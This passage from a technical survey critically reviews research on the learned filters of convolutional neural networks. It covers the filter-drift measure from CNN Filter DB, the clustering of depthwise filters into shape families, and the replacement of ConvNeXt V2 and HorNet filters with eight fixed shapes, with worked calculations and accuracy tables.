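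D also has no natural scale. Banks commonly treat an index below 0.10 as stable and one above 0.25 as a serious change, whatever the sample size. In simulations with 50 borrowers, ten categories and no real change, Potgieter and colleagues found an index of at least 0.25 about 24% of the time. They recommend first deciding how large a change is acceptable, then setting the threshold according to the sample size. A filter survey could use repeated training runs to set its threshold. If D is no larger between two datasets than between two seeds, with the same number of filters in each set, it gives no evidence that the datasets produce different filters.

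### How the distributions form

Gavrikov and Keuper tracked a ResNet-9 during training. Its distributions began bell-shaped, then narrowed along the minor components but not the main ones. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, can't explain this by itself, because dividing each filter by its largest weight cancels any uniform shrinkage.

Gavrikov and Keuper point out that the change resembles the one from early to late layers in trained classifiers. This may mean that late layers have moved further from their random starting weights. But the study followed only one network, and a layer's position could narrow the distributions for other reasons, such as the final averaging over the image.

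A much larger set of snapshots suggests that layers do change at different speeds. For *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen settings and saved each one 20 times during training. They trained other networks, which they call meta-classifiers, to recognise those settings from the weights. The traces of the starting weights faded fastest in the first and last layers. The last layers were fully connected (each output depends on every input), so the result for them is not evidence about late convolutional filters.

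### Tasks and image types

In CNN Filter DB, classifiers, segmentation models, object detectors and GAN generators had similar filter distributions. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute this to shared classification backbones, which is a good explanation for the detectors and segmentation models. It does not fit the collection's 18 CycleGAN generators, which convert images of one kind into another, such as horses into zebras, and normally train from scratch. Their similarity to classifiers is better evidence that different tasks can lead to similar filters.

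GAN discriminators, whose filters look nearly random, were furthest from the other tasks. Classifiers also had a slightly larger average drift than expected. This drift fell when Gavrikov and Keuper left out classifiers with degenerated layers, their term for layers with sparse, repetitive or random-looking filters.

In the 2021 version of the study, Gavrikov and Keuper called the shifts between tasks "higher" than those between depths or within architecture families, even for related architectures trained on the same data. In the 2022 version, however, they described the shifts as mostly independent of task. The numbers may have changed because the later collection is much larger, but without a threshold for a small D, it is hard to tell whether the two descriptions conflict.

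Drift was also low between most image types, with medical images and fractals the main exceptions. Medical networks had extremely sparse filters through the last 80% of their depth, on average. The fractal networks had fewer degenerated layers than usual, so degeneration doesn't explain their unusual distribution. Chance also affects the results for the smallest groups. The only plant network has the same number of filters as MobileNetV2, so even if its filters followed exactly the same distribution as a huge set, D would be about 0.01 by chance.

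Comparing whole groups can also hide differences between networks. Suppose each of two tasks has one network with only blobs and another, equally large, with only edge filters. Pooling gives both tasks half blobs and half edges, so the drift between the tasks is 0, even though the networks within each task have no shapes in common. Something similar may have happened in the collection, since the 2021 version found larger shifts between individual networks than between any groups. A better test of a task's effect would compare D between networks with the same task to D between networks with different tasks, keeping the design and the number of filters the same.

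### The medical follow-up

Later in 2022, Gavrikov and Keuper examined the 16 medical networks more closely. Three were versions of CompNet, the brain-scan design responsible for the spikes. CompNet separates the brain from the rest of the image in two parallel branches, then combines the results and passes them through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Because the filters with only two weight values occur late in the network, Gavrikov and Keuper suspect they are in the autoencoder, but the code was too tangled for them to confirm this. The version trained on horizontal slices of the brain had fewer layers with these filters than the other two.

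They then compared medical networks with networks of similar design trained on other images. The designs were U-Net, a common segmentation network, and DenseNet-121, a classifier in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers in its block:

| Design | Medical images | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | brain and lung scans | cars | minor |
| U-Net | brain and lung scans | seismic data | striking |
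| DenseNet-121 | chest X-rays | ImageNet | slight |
| DenseNet-121 | chest X-rays | a pneumonia dataset, also chest X-rays | largest for this design |

Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that medical networks do not learn fundamentally different filters. The DenseNet results support this, because the largest difference was between networks trained on the same kind of image. The same results also show that the choice of dataset can matter even when the image type doesn't. The seismic U-Net is evidence against the broader claim that filters hardly depend on the images, although one network is not enough to decide the question.

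The comparison includes few networks and no repeated training runs, so it can't separate the effect of the data from variation between runs. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the remaining differences might vanish with more networks, and call for a larger sample. No later study appears to have repeated either the medical comparison or the wider one on a new collection.

### Architecture families and depth

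Within an architecture family, drift was negligible between networks trained on the same task. Among the ResNet classifiers, the exceptions were all very sparse networks. Gavrikov and Keuper left their own oversized networks out of this comparison, so it mainly covers networks for larger images. In 2017, Aygün and colleagues similarly found that the mix of filter clusters changed more with the network's design than with the training images.

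Layers at different depths differ more the further apart they are. When Gavrikov and Keuper divided each network into ten parts from input to output, the last part was the most distinct, followed by the ninth and the first. They also compared the same part across different networks and found that where the networks disagreed depended on the task:

| Task | Where networks differed most |
|---|---|
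| Classification | first and last parts |
| Segmentation | later parts |
| Object detection | first part |
| Face detection | first four parts |

The result for classifiers contradicts the usual view that early layers are similar across networks and only late ones specialise. Gavrikov and Keuper argue for revising the common practice of freezing early layers, or leaving their weights unchanged, when fine-tuning a network. They also found that adversarial training changed filters most in the first and deepest layers.

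Sampling noise inflates D in early layers, however, because they have fewer filters. An early 3×3 layer of ResNet-18 has 4,096 filters, and a late one has up to 262,144. For two networks with the same underlying distribution, the chance formula gives an average D of 0.034 for the early layer and 0.0005 for the late one. The layers counted as the first part of a network also differ between designs. In the usual ResNets they exclude the 7×7 layer that acts on pixels, while in a VGG network they include a 3×3 layer that acts on pixels. Neither problem explains the large differences in the last layers.

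Freezing early filters could still be reasonable even if they really do differ, because two different sets of filters can both suit the new images.

### How the method affects D

D depends on where the boundaries between bins fall. Merging the middle and high bins in the example above gives both sets the same shares for component 1, 0.25 and 0.75, and reduces D from 0.317 to 0.016. The real calculation uses 70 much finer bins, but they run from the smallest to the largest coefficient among the sets being compared, so adding a set with extreme coefficients can widen all the bins and change the drift between two other sets.

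Empty bins would make the formula divide by zero or take the logarithm of zero, so Gavrikov and Keuper replace any share below a small value ε with ε. The choice of ε affects the divergence. If 1% of one set's filters fall in a bin that is empty in the other set, that bin adds 0.09 to the divergence when ε is 10⁻⁶ and 0.18 when ε is 10⁻¹⁰.

Because D compares one component at a time, the two sets of diagonal edge filters described earlier have a D of exactly 0. A joint histogram of all nine components would reveal the difference, but it would need 70⁹ (about 40 quadrillion) bins, far more than there are filters. Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart would be more practical. If it could not separate filters from networks left out of its training, the sets would be similar in a stronger sense than a low D implies.

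Dead filters can have a large effect on D. Suppose one set's coefficients are spread evenly over the 70 bins, and the other set is the same except that half of its filters are all zeros, which fall into one bin per component. D is then 2.10, although the remaining filters have identical distributions. If only 12% are zeros, D is still 0.28. Filters that are merely close to zero count as much as any others, because the normalisation scales them up to full size.

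To test whether such layers explained the shifts, Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the comparisons without layers that looked random or were both sparse and low in entropy. They found no clear correlation between a group's share of degenerated layers and its average drift from other groups, which they attribute to the lack of well-founded thresholds. Changing the sparsity threshold strongly affected D, and a stricter entropy threshold makes the remaining distributions more alike whatever caused the original difference.

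Gavrikov and Keuper nevertheless state on a conference poster about the study that "without degeneration" the distributions are mostly independent of task, image type and depth. Their test was inconclusive, so it doesn't justify such a firm statement.

### Traces of the training data

Training data can leave detectable traces in the weights even when D is low. Eilertsen and colleagues trained meta-classifiers that recognised, with fairly high accuracy, which of five small-image datasets a network had learned from. Even 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, contained useful information. The traces were clearer in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones.

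A much simpler classifier, using only summary statistics for each layer, was nearly as accurate. Its most useful features for identifying the dataset were the largest differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer, which relate to how strongly the filters respond to edges. D might not reflect these differences, because it leaves out the overall size of each filter and pools filters from many layers. Two of the five datasets were also easy to tell apart from the others because they contain only grey images, which may leave a recognisable pattern in filters that take colour input.

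These results partly support Gavrikov and Keuper, since the starting weights, activation function and training algorithm were generally easier to recognise than the dataset. *WeightCLIP* (Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes information about the training data as competing with training noise, other settings and the many equivalent ways to arrange the same weights. Its method learns a compressed representation that places networks trained on similar data close together, which requires examples from each dataset. Representations that learn only to reconstruct weights don't reliably arrange networks by their data, so a general-purpose measure such as D could easily miss the effect of the data too.

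### From similar filters to pre-training

Gavrikov and Keuper argue that pre-training images need not resemble those in the final task, because filters trained on different images have similar distributions. The medical follow-up repeats the argument and recommends pre-training medical networks on varied images from any source. Neither study tested this by fine-tuning a network.

The main weakness of D is that it doesn't measure which channels a filter connects. Shuffling the filters within each layer of a trained ResNet-18 would leave every layer's histograms unchanged, so D between the original and shuffled networks would be 0. But the filters would act on the wrong feature maps, and the shuffled network would almost certainly stop working. In depthwise-separable networks, D also excludes the pointwise layers, which hold most of the weights. Similar distributions therefore don't guarantee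 that one network's weights are a good starting point for another task.

Gavrikov and Keuper support their conclusion by citing earlier success with fractal pre-training, but the fractal networks were among the outliers in their own comparison. If fractals work well for pre-training despite producing unusual filters, then successful transfer does not require similar filters.

A direct test would be to pre-train one network design from scratch on several datasets of equal size, with several seeds each, and fine-tune every network on the same target images. Equally good results from all the pre-training datasets would support the conclusion without using D. D would be shown to be useful for choosing a pre-trained network only if low drift from a network trained on the target images predicted better results after fine-tuning. The test should include networks with shuffled filters, to separate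 the benefit of the filters' shapes from that of their connections. It should also vary the size and diversity of the pre-training data independently, because Gavrikov and Keuper's conclusion depends on both and CNN Filter DB can't separate them.

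## Clustering depthwise filters into families

The drift D measures how much two sets of filters differ, but it doesn't show which shapes either set contains. Zahra Babaiee and colleagues tried to name the shapes of depthwise filters in two 2024 studies. *Neural Echos* looked for centre-surround patterns, and *Unveiling the Unseen* then sorted most of the filters into about ten classes.

### Three clusters in *Neural Echos*

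In *Neural Echos*, Babaiee and colleagues first looked at random samples of filters from public ImageNet networks. In depthwise networks such as ConvNeXt, HorNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, many filters had their largest weights in the centre, and many others had them around the centre. The researchers saw no repeated patterns in the standard filters of VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201.

Babaiee and colleagues then grouped the filters with k-means clustering. This algorithm starts with k provisional cluster centres, assigns each filter to the nearest one, moves each cluster centre to the average of its filters, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They applied min-max scaling and set k to 3, expecting one cluster of filters with excitatory (positive) centres, one of filters with inhibitory (negative) centres, and one for everything else. The averages of two clusters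 showed clear centre-surround patterns, while the third was cluttered.

Babaiee and colleagues call this clustering unbiased, but k-means always returns the number of clusters it is given, and they chose three because they expected this result. A cluster's average can also show a pattern that its members lack. The average of one ResNet-50 cluster had a centre-surround pattern that the researchers could not see in the individual filters, so the sample filters they show from each cluster are better evidence than the averages.

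The three shares were similar across sizes of the same design. ConvNeXt V2 is more accurate than ConvNeXt and had far fewer filters in the mixed cluster. Babaiee and colleagues see this as a sign that centre-surround filters help. But ConvNeXt V2 also has an extra normalisation layer and a different training method, either of which could account for its higher accuracy.

They tested the idea more directly by starting depthwise filters as differences of Gaussians, half with positive and half with negative centres, instead of as random numbers:

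| Network | Filter size | Centre-surround start | Random start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer-512 | 9×9 | 66.34% | 64.00% | 2.34 points |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 7×7 | 76.74% | 76.17% | 0.57 points |
| HorNet Tiny | 7×7 | 76.40% | 76.06% | 0.34 points |

These accuracies are on ImageNet, and ConvNeXt and HorNet were trained for only 50 epochs. Without repeated runs, the two smaller gains could be partly due to chance. With positive centres only, ConvMixer reached 64.78%, so most of its gain depended on having both signs. On CIFAR-10, the new starting weights made little or no difference, and the trained filters had no clear patterns. Babaiee and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small images and few classes.

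### Squeezing each filter into one number

For *Unveiling the Unseen*, the same researchers plotted ConvNeXt's 7×7 filters along their first three principal components. The points formed several separate groups, four of them especially clear, so there seemed to be more families than two. To find them, the researchers used an autoencoder:

1. They subtracted each filter's mean and scaled the result to unit length.
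2. They trained the autoencoder to compress each filter through layers of 32, 16, 8 and 4 values to a single number between 0 and 1, the code, and to rebuild the filter from it. The training rewarded a high mean-centred cosine between the original and the rebuilt filter. The 5×5 and 7×7 filters each had their own autoencoder.
3. They decoded 500 evenly spaced codes from 0 to 1. The result was a strip of gradually changing shapes, on which they labelled the recognisable stretches by hand.
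4. They decoded 10,000 codes and compared every filter with all the resulting shapes. A filter received the label of the closest shape if their cosine dissimilarity (1 minus the mean-centred cosine) was below 0.3 for 7×7 filters or 0.2 for 5×5 filters. Otherwise it remained unclassified.

Step 4 doesn't use the autoencoder's code for the filter, because that code may not give the best match. The code is a single number because that is easy to draw and label, although a longer code would have rebuilt the filters more accurately.

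### The families

The labelled strip for 7×7 filters has ten classes, which form four families. The 5×5 strip adds a fifth:

| Family | Shape | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| On-centre and off-centre | a spot with a surround of the opposite sign | 2 |
| Cross | a strong centre with arms along the middle row and column | 2 |
| First derivative | a horizontal or vertical edge filter | 4 |
| Second derivative | a stripe between flanks of the opposite sign | 2 |
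| Square (5×5 only) | a solid block towards one corner | 2 |

Each shape occurs with both signs. *Unveiling the Unseen* counts eight main classes in its introduction, apparently leaving out the second derivatives, which are rare.

The researchers identify the on-centre shape as a difference of Gaussians and the edge filters as its derivatives. Lindeberg and colleagues say the same clusters resemble Gaussians and their derivatives. The clustering can't show which description is right, because subtracting the mean turns a plain blob into a centre-surround pattern. The on-centre family can therefore include both filters that blur an image and filters that don't respond to uniform lighting.

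Crosses have no standard formula. The closest that the researchers found is the sum of a vertical and a horizontal ridge:

exp(−x² / 2σ²) + exp(−y² / 2σ²)

At σ = 0.5, the middle 5×5 cells of a 7×7 grid are

```
0.00  0.14  1.00  0.14  0.00
0.14  0.27  1.14  0.27  0.14
1.00  1.14  2.00  1.14  1.00
0.14  0.27  1.14  0.27  0.14
0.00  0.14  1.00  0.14  0.00
```

The two ridges overlap at the centre, so the centre is always twice as high as the ends of the arms. Real crosses have an even stronger centre. Adding a narrow round Gaussian would supply the missing weight, which would make a cross partly an on-centre filter.

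The difference between the two shapes also depends on grid size. The mean-centred cosine between this cross and the 3×3 blob from the introduction is 0.66 on a 7×7 grid, with zeros around the blob, but 0.97 on a 3×3 grid, where the cross loses most of its arms. Some families therefore look nearly the same in small filters, which may be one reason the autoencoder fitted 3×3 filters poorly. The researchers again attribute the poor fit to small filters lying closer together in angle.

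For 3×3 filters, the researchers returned to k-means, with min-max scaling and ten clusters. The clusters from MobileNetV3 again included on-centre, off-centre and edge-like shapes. The researchers also found centre-surround shapes in RepLKNet-XL, which has 27×27 filters. These shapes were mainly in the early layers and filled only a small area in the middle of the grid. The examples were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how common such filters are.

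The squares appear in nearly all the networks with 5×5 filters, but mostly in one or two layers. They sit towards the upper left or lower right corner, and the positive and negative squares in any one network sit towards the same corner. The researchers suggest that a larger block does not fit properly in the middle of a 5×5 grid.

In EfficientNet-B4, the squares are concentrated in layer 22. The filters in this layer move two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the feature maps. A block with an even width suits such steps because it covers whole pairs of pixels, but it can't be centred on a grid five pixels wide. That could explain where the squares occur and why they are off-centre, though this is a conjecture.

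### How many filters fit

*Unveiling the Unseen* gives these shares for ten networks with 7×7 filters:

| Network | Largest training set | ImageNet accuracy | Filters classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 22,000 classes | 83.9% | 98.16% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 1,000 classes | 83.0% | 97.33% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 22,000 classes | 86.6% | 96.63% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 1,000 classes | 82.1% | 95.21% |
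| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 22,000 classes | 88.7% | 92.41% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 1,000 classes | 84.3% | 90.82% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 1,000 classes | 86.3% | 82.08% |
| HorNet Tiny | 1,000 classes | 82.8% | 80.71% |
| MogaNet Small | 1,000 classes | 83.4% | 78.87% |
| ConvMixer-768 | 1,000 classes | 80.1% | 56.64% |

For 5×5 filters, the share ranges from 50% in a pruned EfficientNet to 87% in MobileNetV3 Large.

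Even the lowest of these shares is far above what random filters would reach, but a filter doesn't have to match a shape closely to be counted. At a cosine of 0.7, the decoded shape accounts for only 0.7² = 49% of the variance in the filter's weights. Two filters that each have a cosine of 0.7 with the same shape can have a cosine as low as 2 × 0.49 − 1 = −0.02 with each other. For 5×5 filters the threshold is 0.8, which raises the share of variance to 64% and the minimum cosine between filters to 0.28. The researchers describe the classification as highly accurate, but there are no correct labels to check it against.

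The researchers also trained the autoencoder on filters from the same networks they then scored. Most of the 7×7 networks are ConvNeXt or ConvNeXt V2, so the strip probably represents their filters better than those of HorNet or MogaNet. Training the autoencoder without one design and then classifying that design's filters would have been a fairer test.

ConvMixer's low share of classifiable filters seems to be due largely to noise. Its filters often resemble the usual shapes but have irregular weights that push them below the threshold. The researchers trained a second ConvMixer starting from a mix of clean centre-surround, cross and derivative filters. After 50 epochs, 96.03% of its filters were classifiable, and its accuracy was 69.01%, compared with 66.35% from a random start. The mix had hardly changed, so the high share mainly shows that clean starting shapes survive training. The researchers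 ran this comparison only once, without tuning.

The share given for the randomly initialized ConvMixer, 56.65%, is identical to the share listed for a public ConvMixer-768, which had trained for longer and reached 80.1% accuracy. One of the two figures is probably a copying error.

### Do better networks have clearer families?

The researchers conclude that more accurate networks generally have more classifiable filters. Across the ten networks in the table, the correlation between accuracy and the share of filters classified is 0.50, but it falls to 0.07 without ConvMixer. ConvNeXt V2 Huge is a counterexample. When trained on the standard 1,000 classes, it is more accurate than either Tiny version, but the share of its filters that fit a family is about 15 percentage points lower.

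The same happens in other designs. These are the shares for networks trained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet:

| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | Larger still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 97.33% | – | 93.38% | 90.82% | 82.08% (Huge) |
| ConvNeXt | 95.21% | 94.68% | 93.57% | 91.26% | – |
| HorNet | 80.71% | 79.09% | 72.86% | 68.58% | – |
| MogaNet | 80.82% | 78.87% | 70.22% | 58.49% | 55.30% (XLarge) |

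Larger versions of a design are usually more accurate, so the relationship tends to reverse within a design. This may be because a large network has more filters than it needs, and some of them stay noisy. The extra filters may also have rarer shapes, which analyzing the unclassified filters might reveal.

More training data has a less consistent effect than *Unveiling the Unseen* suggests. Training on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet raised the share in ConvNeXt V2 Huge by about ten points. In the original ConvNeXt, it lowered the share from 95.21% to 88.09% for Tiny and from 91.26% to 88.93% for Large, and barely changed it for Small and Base.

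Very little data may prevent clear shapes from forming. When the researchers trained a ConvMixer on ten ImageNet classes for 200 epochs without regularisation, so that it would overfit, its filters had no clear patterns, and neither did those of a ConvMixer trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that the shapes are linked to generalisation rather than memorisation. But regularisation also shrinks weights that the task doesn't need, so without it, noise from the random initialisation could remain whether or not the network memorises its images. Training on ten classes with regularisation would help separate these explanations.

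### Changes with depth and between runs

On-centre and off-centre filters dominate the early layers of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, which has 18 depthwise layers. In later layers, the share of these filters and of first derivatives falls while crosses become more common, until crosses make up almost the entire last layer. The feature maps in that layer are only seven pixels wide for an ordinary 224-pixel image, so a cross combines values from much of the row and column through each position.

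EfficientNet-B4 has far fewer crosses. Its first 5×5 layer consists mostly of unclassified filters, and squares are prominent in layer 22. Layer 16 has an unusually high share of classifiable filters, both in the public network and in the two that the researchers trained from different seeds, so this pattern probably comes from the network's design or training method rather than its random initial weights. Layers 16 and 22 each begin a new block, and the researchers suggest that training may prioritise such layers.

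In HorNet Tiny, almost no filter in layer 14 fits a family. Sample filters from this layer look irregular, while those from layers 13 and 15 have the usual shapes. The three larger HorNets have no such layer. The researchers could not find the cause, and it would take a second training run to tell whether it lies in the Tiny design or in that one run. HorNet Tiny is still slightly more accurate than ConvNeXt Tiny (82.8% versus 82.1%), so one layer of irregular filters does not necessarily reduce accuracy much.

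Networks of the same design mostly have a similar mix of families across sizes and training sets, as in *Neural Echos*. MogaNet is an exception, since its share of first derivatives varies. Eleven of the ConvNeXt V2 networks have one balance of centre-surround filters and crosses, and the other seven have another. Merging each cross class with the centre-surround class of the same sign nearly removed this difference. In every network, about half of the merged filters had positive centres and half had negative ones.

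### Separate clusters or a continuous range

The split in ConvNeXt V2 could mean that some of these networks really have more crosses, as the researchers believe. It could also mean that many filters lie close to a hand-drawn boundary, where slightly longer arms change their label. A filter halfway between the blob and the cross described above would have a cosine of 0.91 with each, so it would easily count as classified, but its label would depend on small details.

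A high share of classified filters doesn't prove that the families are separate. Suppose a network has only edge filters, spread evenly over all angles, and the templates are the four first-derivative classes. The cosine similarity of two edge filters is the cosine of the angle between their directions. No filter is more than 45° from the nearest template, and cos 45° is 0.71, so every filter passes the 7×7 threshold. The method would sort all the filters into four families, although there are no gaps between them. At the stricter 5×5 threshold, it would still classify 82%.

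Encoding each filter as a single number puts the filters in an artificial order. Edge filters can vary in angle, width and position, blobs in size, and crosses in the length of their arms. The autoencoder has to arrange all these shapes along one line, so it can place unrelated families next to each other and separate similar ones. Between two families, it usually produces intermediate shapes, whether or not any real filters look like them. How smooth the strip looks is therefore not evidence of whether the filters form a continuum or distinct clusters.

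The best evidence for real clusters in *Unveiling the Unseen* is the plot of ConvNeXt's principal components, because it doesn't depend on the code or the hand-drawn labels. But the plot covers only one design and three of the 48 dimensions, and the researchers judged the groups by eye. A stronger test would count how many filters lie midway between two family averages. If such filters were much rarer than in smoothed noise with the same correlations, the families would be distinct.

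Even without gaps between them, the families could be a useful summary, as colour names are for a continuous range of colours. But researchers would then have to choose the number of families. In a later study, Babaiee and colleagues reduced the filters to eight shapes.

### Earlier groupings of standard filters

Earlier researchers had also clustered filters, often to make networks smaller, and chose the number of clusters to suit that purpose. *Deep Clustered Convolutional Kernels* (2015) used k-means to merge 150 first-layer filters of a traffic-sign network into 32. Using fewer clusters shrinks the network more but represents the original filters less accurately. In *Exploiting Kernel Sparsity and Entropy for Interpretable CNN Compression* (2018), the number of clusters varies by input channel, and the most important channels keep all their filters. Neither method requires the clusters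 to correspond to natural families.

K-means works best when clusters are roughly round. A Gaussian mixture model describes the data as a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, each with its own position and spread. As *Explaining Model Overfitting in CNNs via GMM Clustering* (2024) points out in a study of feature maps, this kind of model can also fit elongated clusters, but the number of clusters must still be chosen in advance.

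Aygün and colleagues used both methods on standard 3×3 filters in 2017. With k-means, they grouped the filters into ten clusters, whose averages generally included some with the weight concentrated on the left, right, top or bottom. They then fitted a mixture of 1,000 components to VGG-16's filters, ignoring correlations between weights within each component. Many such simple components can together approximate one continuous, irregular distribution, so the filters don't necessarily form 1,000 families.

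Aygün and colleagues still found the mixture useful for training a new network on photographs of scenes, during which they penalized filters that were unlikely under the mixture. After 25,000 training steps and fine-tuning on sketches, the network's top five guesses included the correct class 40.75% of the time, compared with 33.05% without the penalty. After 50,000 steps, the gain fell from 7.7 points to 3.45.

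These results fit poorly with the claim, made in both studies by Babaiee and colleagues, that standard filters lack visible structure. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* examined one unit at a time and found that the filters of a unit in VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50 often look like scaled copies of a single "blueprint". A random sample from a whole network mixes filters from many units, which could hide this similarity. The blueprints themselves may still be more varied than depthwise filters.

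Standard 3×3 filters also show a kind of cross pattern. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2019) found in *ACNet* that the weights in the middle row and column are usually larger than those in the corners, and that removing them lowers accuracy more than removing the corner weights does.

To improve training, Ding and colleagues added a 1×3 and a 3×1 layer alongside each 3×3 layer and summed the outputs. After training, they merged the extra weights into the middle row and column of the 3×3 filters, so the finished network was no larger than the original. On CIFAR-10, this raised ResNet-56's accuracy from 94.31% to 95.09%. In every layer, the extra weights strengthened the cross formed by the middle row and column, although they could have cancelled the existing weights there.

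Ding and colleagues' finding differs from the cross family in depthwise filters. They compared the average size of the weights at each position, and a layer with no cross-shaped filters can produce their result. If half its filters are horizontal bars and half are vertical bars, the averages form a cross. A layer of 3×3 blobs would also produce their result, because a blob's corner weights are its smallest.

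## Reducing thousands of depthwise filters to eight

Filters in the same class of *Unveiling the Unseen* can differ in width and noise, so its ten classes do not limit the number of distinct filters. The workshop paper *We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters Than We Thought* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) reported that eight fixed filters could replace the thousands in ConvNeXt V2 with little loss of accuracy. In the full study, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), Babaiee and colleagues claim that depthwise-separable networks converge to these eight shapes whatever their task or architecture. This is a stricter version of their earlier master key filters hypothesis, which was based on transferring filters between networks and set no limit on the number of shapes.

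### Fitting a fixed shape to a learned filter

The method replaces each learned filter f with the closest copy of a fixed shape f′. The copy can be stronger, weaker or reversed in sign, and can have a constant added to all its weights:

f ≈ a·f′ + b

Least squares finds the a and b that minimise the sum of squared differences over all the weights:

E = Σ (fᵢ − a·f′ᵢ − b)²

At the minimum, the slope of E with respect to b is zero. This means that the differences fᵢ − a·f′ᵢ − b add up to zero, so

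b = mean(f) − a · mean(f′)

Substituting this into E and setting the slope with respect to a to zero gives

a = Σ (fᵢ − mean(f)) · (f′ᵢ − mean(f′)) / Σ (f′ᵢ − mean(f′))²

If f′ has zero mean and unit length, as in the study, a is Σ f′ᵢfᵢ and b is the mean of f.

A 3×3 example with the edge filter from the introduction shows the calculation:

```
learned filter    edge filter    best copy

 0  1  2          -1  0  1       -1  1  3
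-3  1  5          -1  0  1       -1  1  3
 0  1  2          -1  0  1       -1  1  3
```

The edge filter's mean is 0 and its squared weights add up to 6. Multiplying the two filters weight by weight and adding the products gives 12, so a = 12/6 = 2. The learned filter's mean is 1, so b = 1.

The copy doesn't reproduce the filter's stronger middle row. Its squared errors add up to 12, while the learned filter's squared deviations from its own mean add up to 36, so the copy explains two thirds of the variance. This share is always the square of the mean-centred cosine, so the closest shape is the one whose cosine has the largest absolute value. Here the cosine is 0.82. The 3×3 blob would explain none of this filter's variance, because its best a is 0.

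Every replacement filter combines one of the eight shapes with a flat square, because b adds a uniform blur of the input to the output.

### The search

Babaiee and colleagues took their candidate shapes from an autoencoder like the one in *Unveiling the Unseen*, trained on 7×7 filters from public networks. They decoded 50 evenly spaced codes and replaced every depthwise filter in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the best copy of its closest candidate. They then reduced the set step by step, without retraining the network:

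1. They removed each candidate in turn and measured the network's accuracy without it.
2. They permanently dropped the candidate whose removal cost the least accuracy, then repeated the test on the rest. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten candidates remained, and the curve bent sharply at around eight.
3. They took the ten best candidates, decoded four more codes near each one, and ran the removal again on this larger set. They kept the eight shapes that remained near the bend.

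A second search, on the smaller ConvNeXt V2 Pico, found a similar set. The table describes the eight shapes by their largest weights and lists the models that Lindeberg and colleagues later fitted to them. The last column shows how many filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny are closest to each modelled shape.

| Filter | Largest weights | Model | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 below the centre, −0.23 at the centre | shifted vertical difference | 164 |
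| 2 | 0.85 right of the centre, −0.46 at the centre | shifted horizontal difference | 132 |
| 3 | 0.88 above the centre, −0.36 at the centre | shifted vertical difference | 211 |
| 4 | 0.87 left of the centre, −0.35 at the centre, −0.30 to its right | shifted horizontal difference | 167 |
| 5 | 0.54 left of the centre, −0.53 to its right | centred horizontal difference | 154 |
| 6 | 0.68 below the centre, −0.47 above it | centred vertical difference | 705 |
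| 7 | 0.98 at the centre, slightly negative elsewhere | sharpening filter | 915 |
| 8 | 0.92 at the centre, about 0.15 at its four nearest neighbours | small Gaussian blob | 4,176 |

Both groups describe Filters 1 to 4 as differences between neighbouring pixels, but the positive weight is much larger than the negative one. A filter with a single nonzero weight, one cell from the centre, would only shift the feature map by one pixel. Filter 1 has a mean-centred cosine of 0.95 with such a filter and 0.82 with a balanced pair of −1 and +1. Filters 3 and 4 resemble both about equally, and only Filter 2 is clearly closer to the balanced pair.

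Babaiee and colleagues identify Filter 7 as a difference of Gaussians. It has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with a filter whose only weight is at the centre, which would leave the feature map unchanged. Its similarity with Filter 8 is 0.91, so one template could have covered both under the 0.7 threshold in *Unveiling the Unseen*. But the search kept both, which suggests that accuracy depends on finer differences than that threshold captures.

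### Replacing filters without retraining

Babaiee and colleagues tested the eight shapes on five sizes of ConvNeXt V2 and two of HorNet. For comparison, they also used evenly spaced candidates that had not gone through the search. The table shows ImageNet accuracy:

| Network | Learned filters | Original | 50 evenly spaced | 25 evenly spaced | 10 evenly spaced | 8 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
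| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 23.4% | 73.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 1.0% | 76.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 18,048 | 84.9% | 80.5% | 72.8% | 1.4% | 79.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 27,072 | 85.8% | 83.2% | 79.6% | 3.0% | 81.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 2.0% | 82.8% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 79.4% | 78.3% | 66.3% | 76.0% |
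| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

Replacing the learned filters with copies of the selected eight lowers accuracy by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points. This loss is small for such a drastic change, but the learned filters do contain useful information that the copies lack. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, the error rate rises from 17.0% to 23.3%, an increase of more than a third.

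ConvNeXt V2 Huge loses the least accuracy, although only 82% of its filters fitted a family in *Unveiling the Unseen*, compared with 97% for Tiny. How closely a network's filters match a few shapes is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy the network loses when those filters are replaced. A large network may have more spare filters, so errors in some of them matter less.

The eight shapes transfer well to HorNet, which Babaiee and colleagues regard as evidence that the shapes are universal, since the search used only ConvNeXt V2. But HorNet did better with 25 evenly spaced candidates than with the selected eight. It also kept most of its accuracy with ten such candidates, whereas ten ruined every ConvNeXt V2 network. HorNet therefore seems to depend less on this particular selection than ConvNeXt V2 does.

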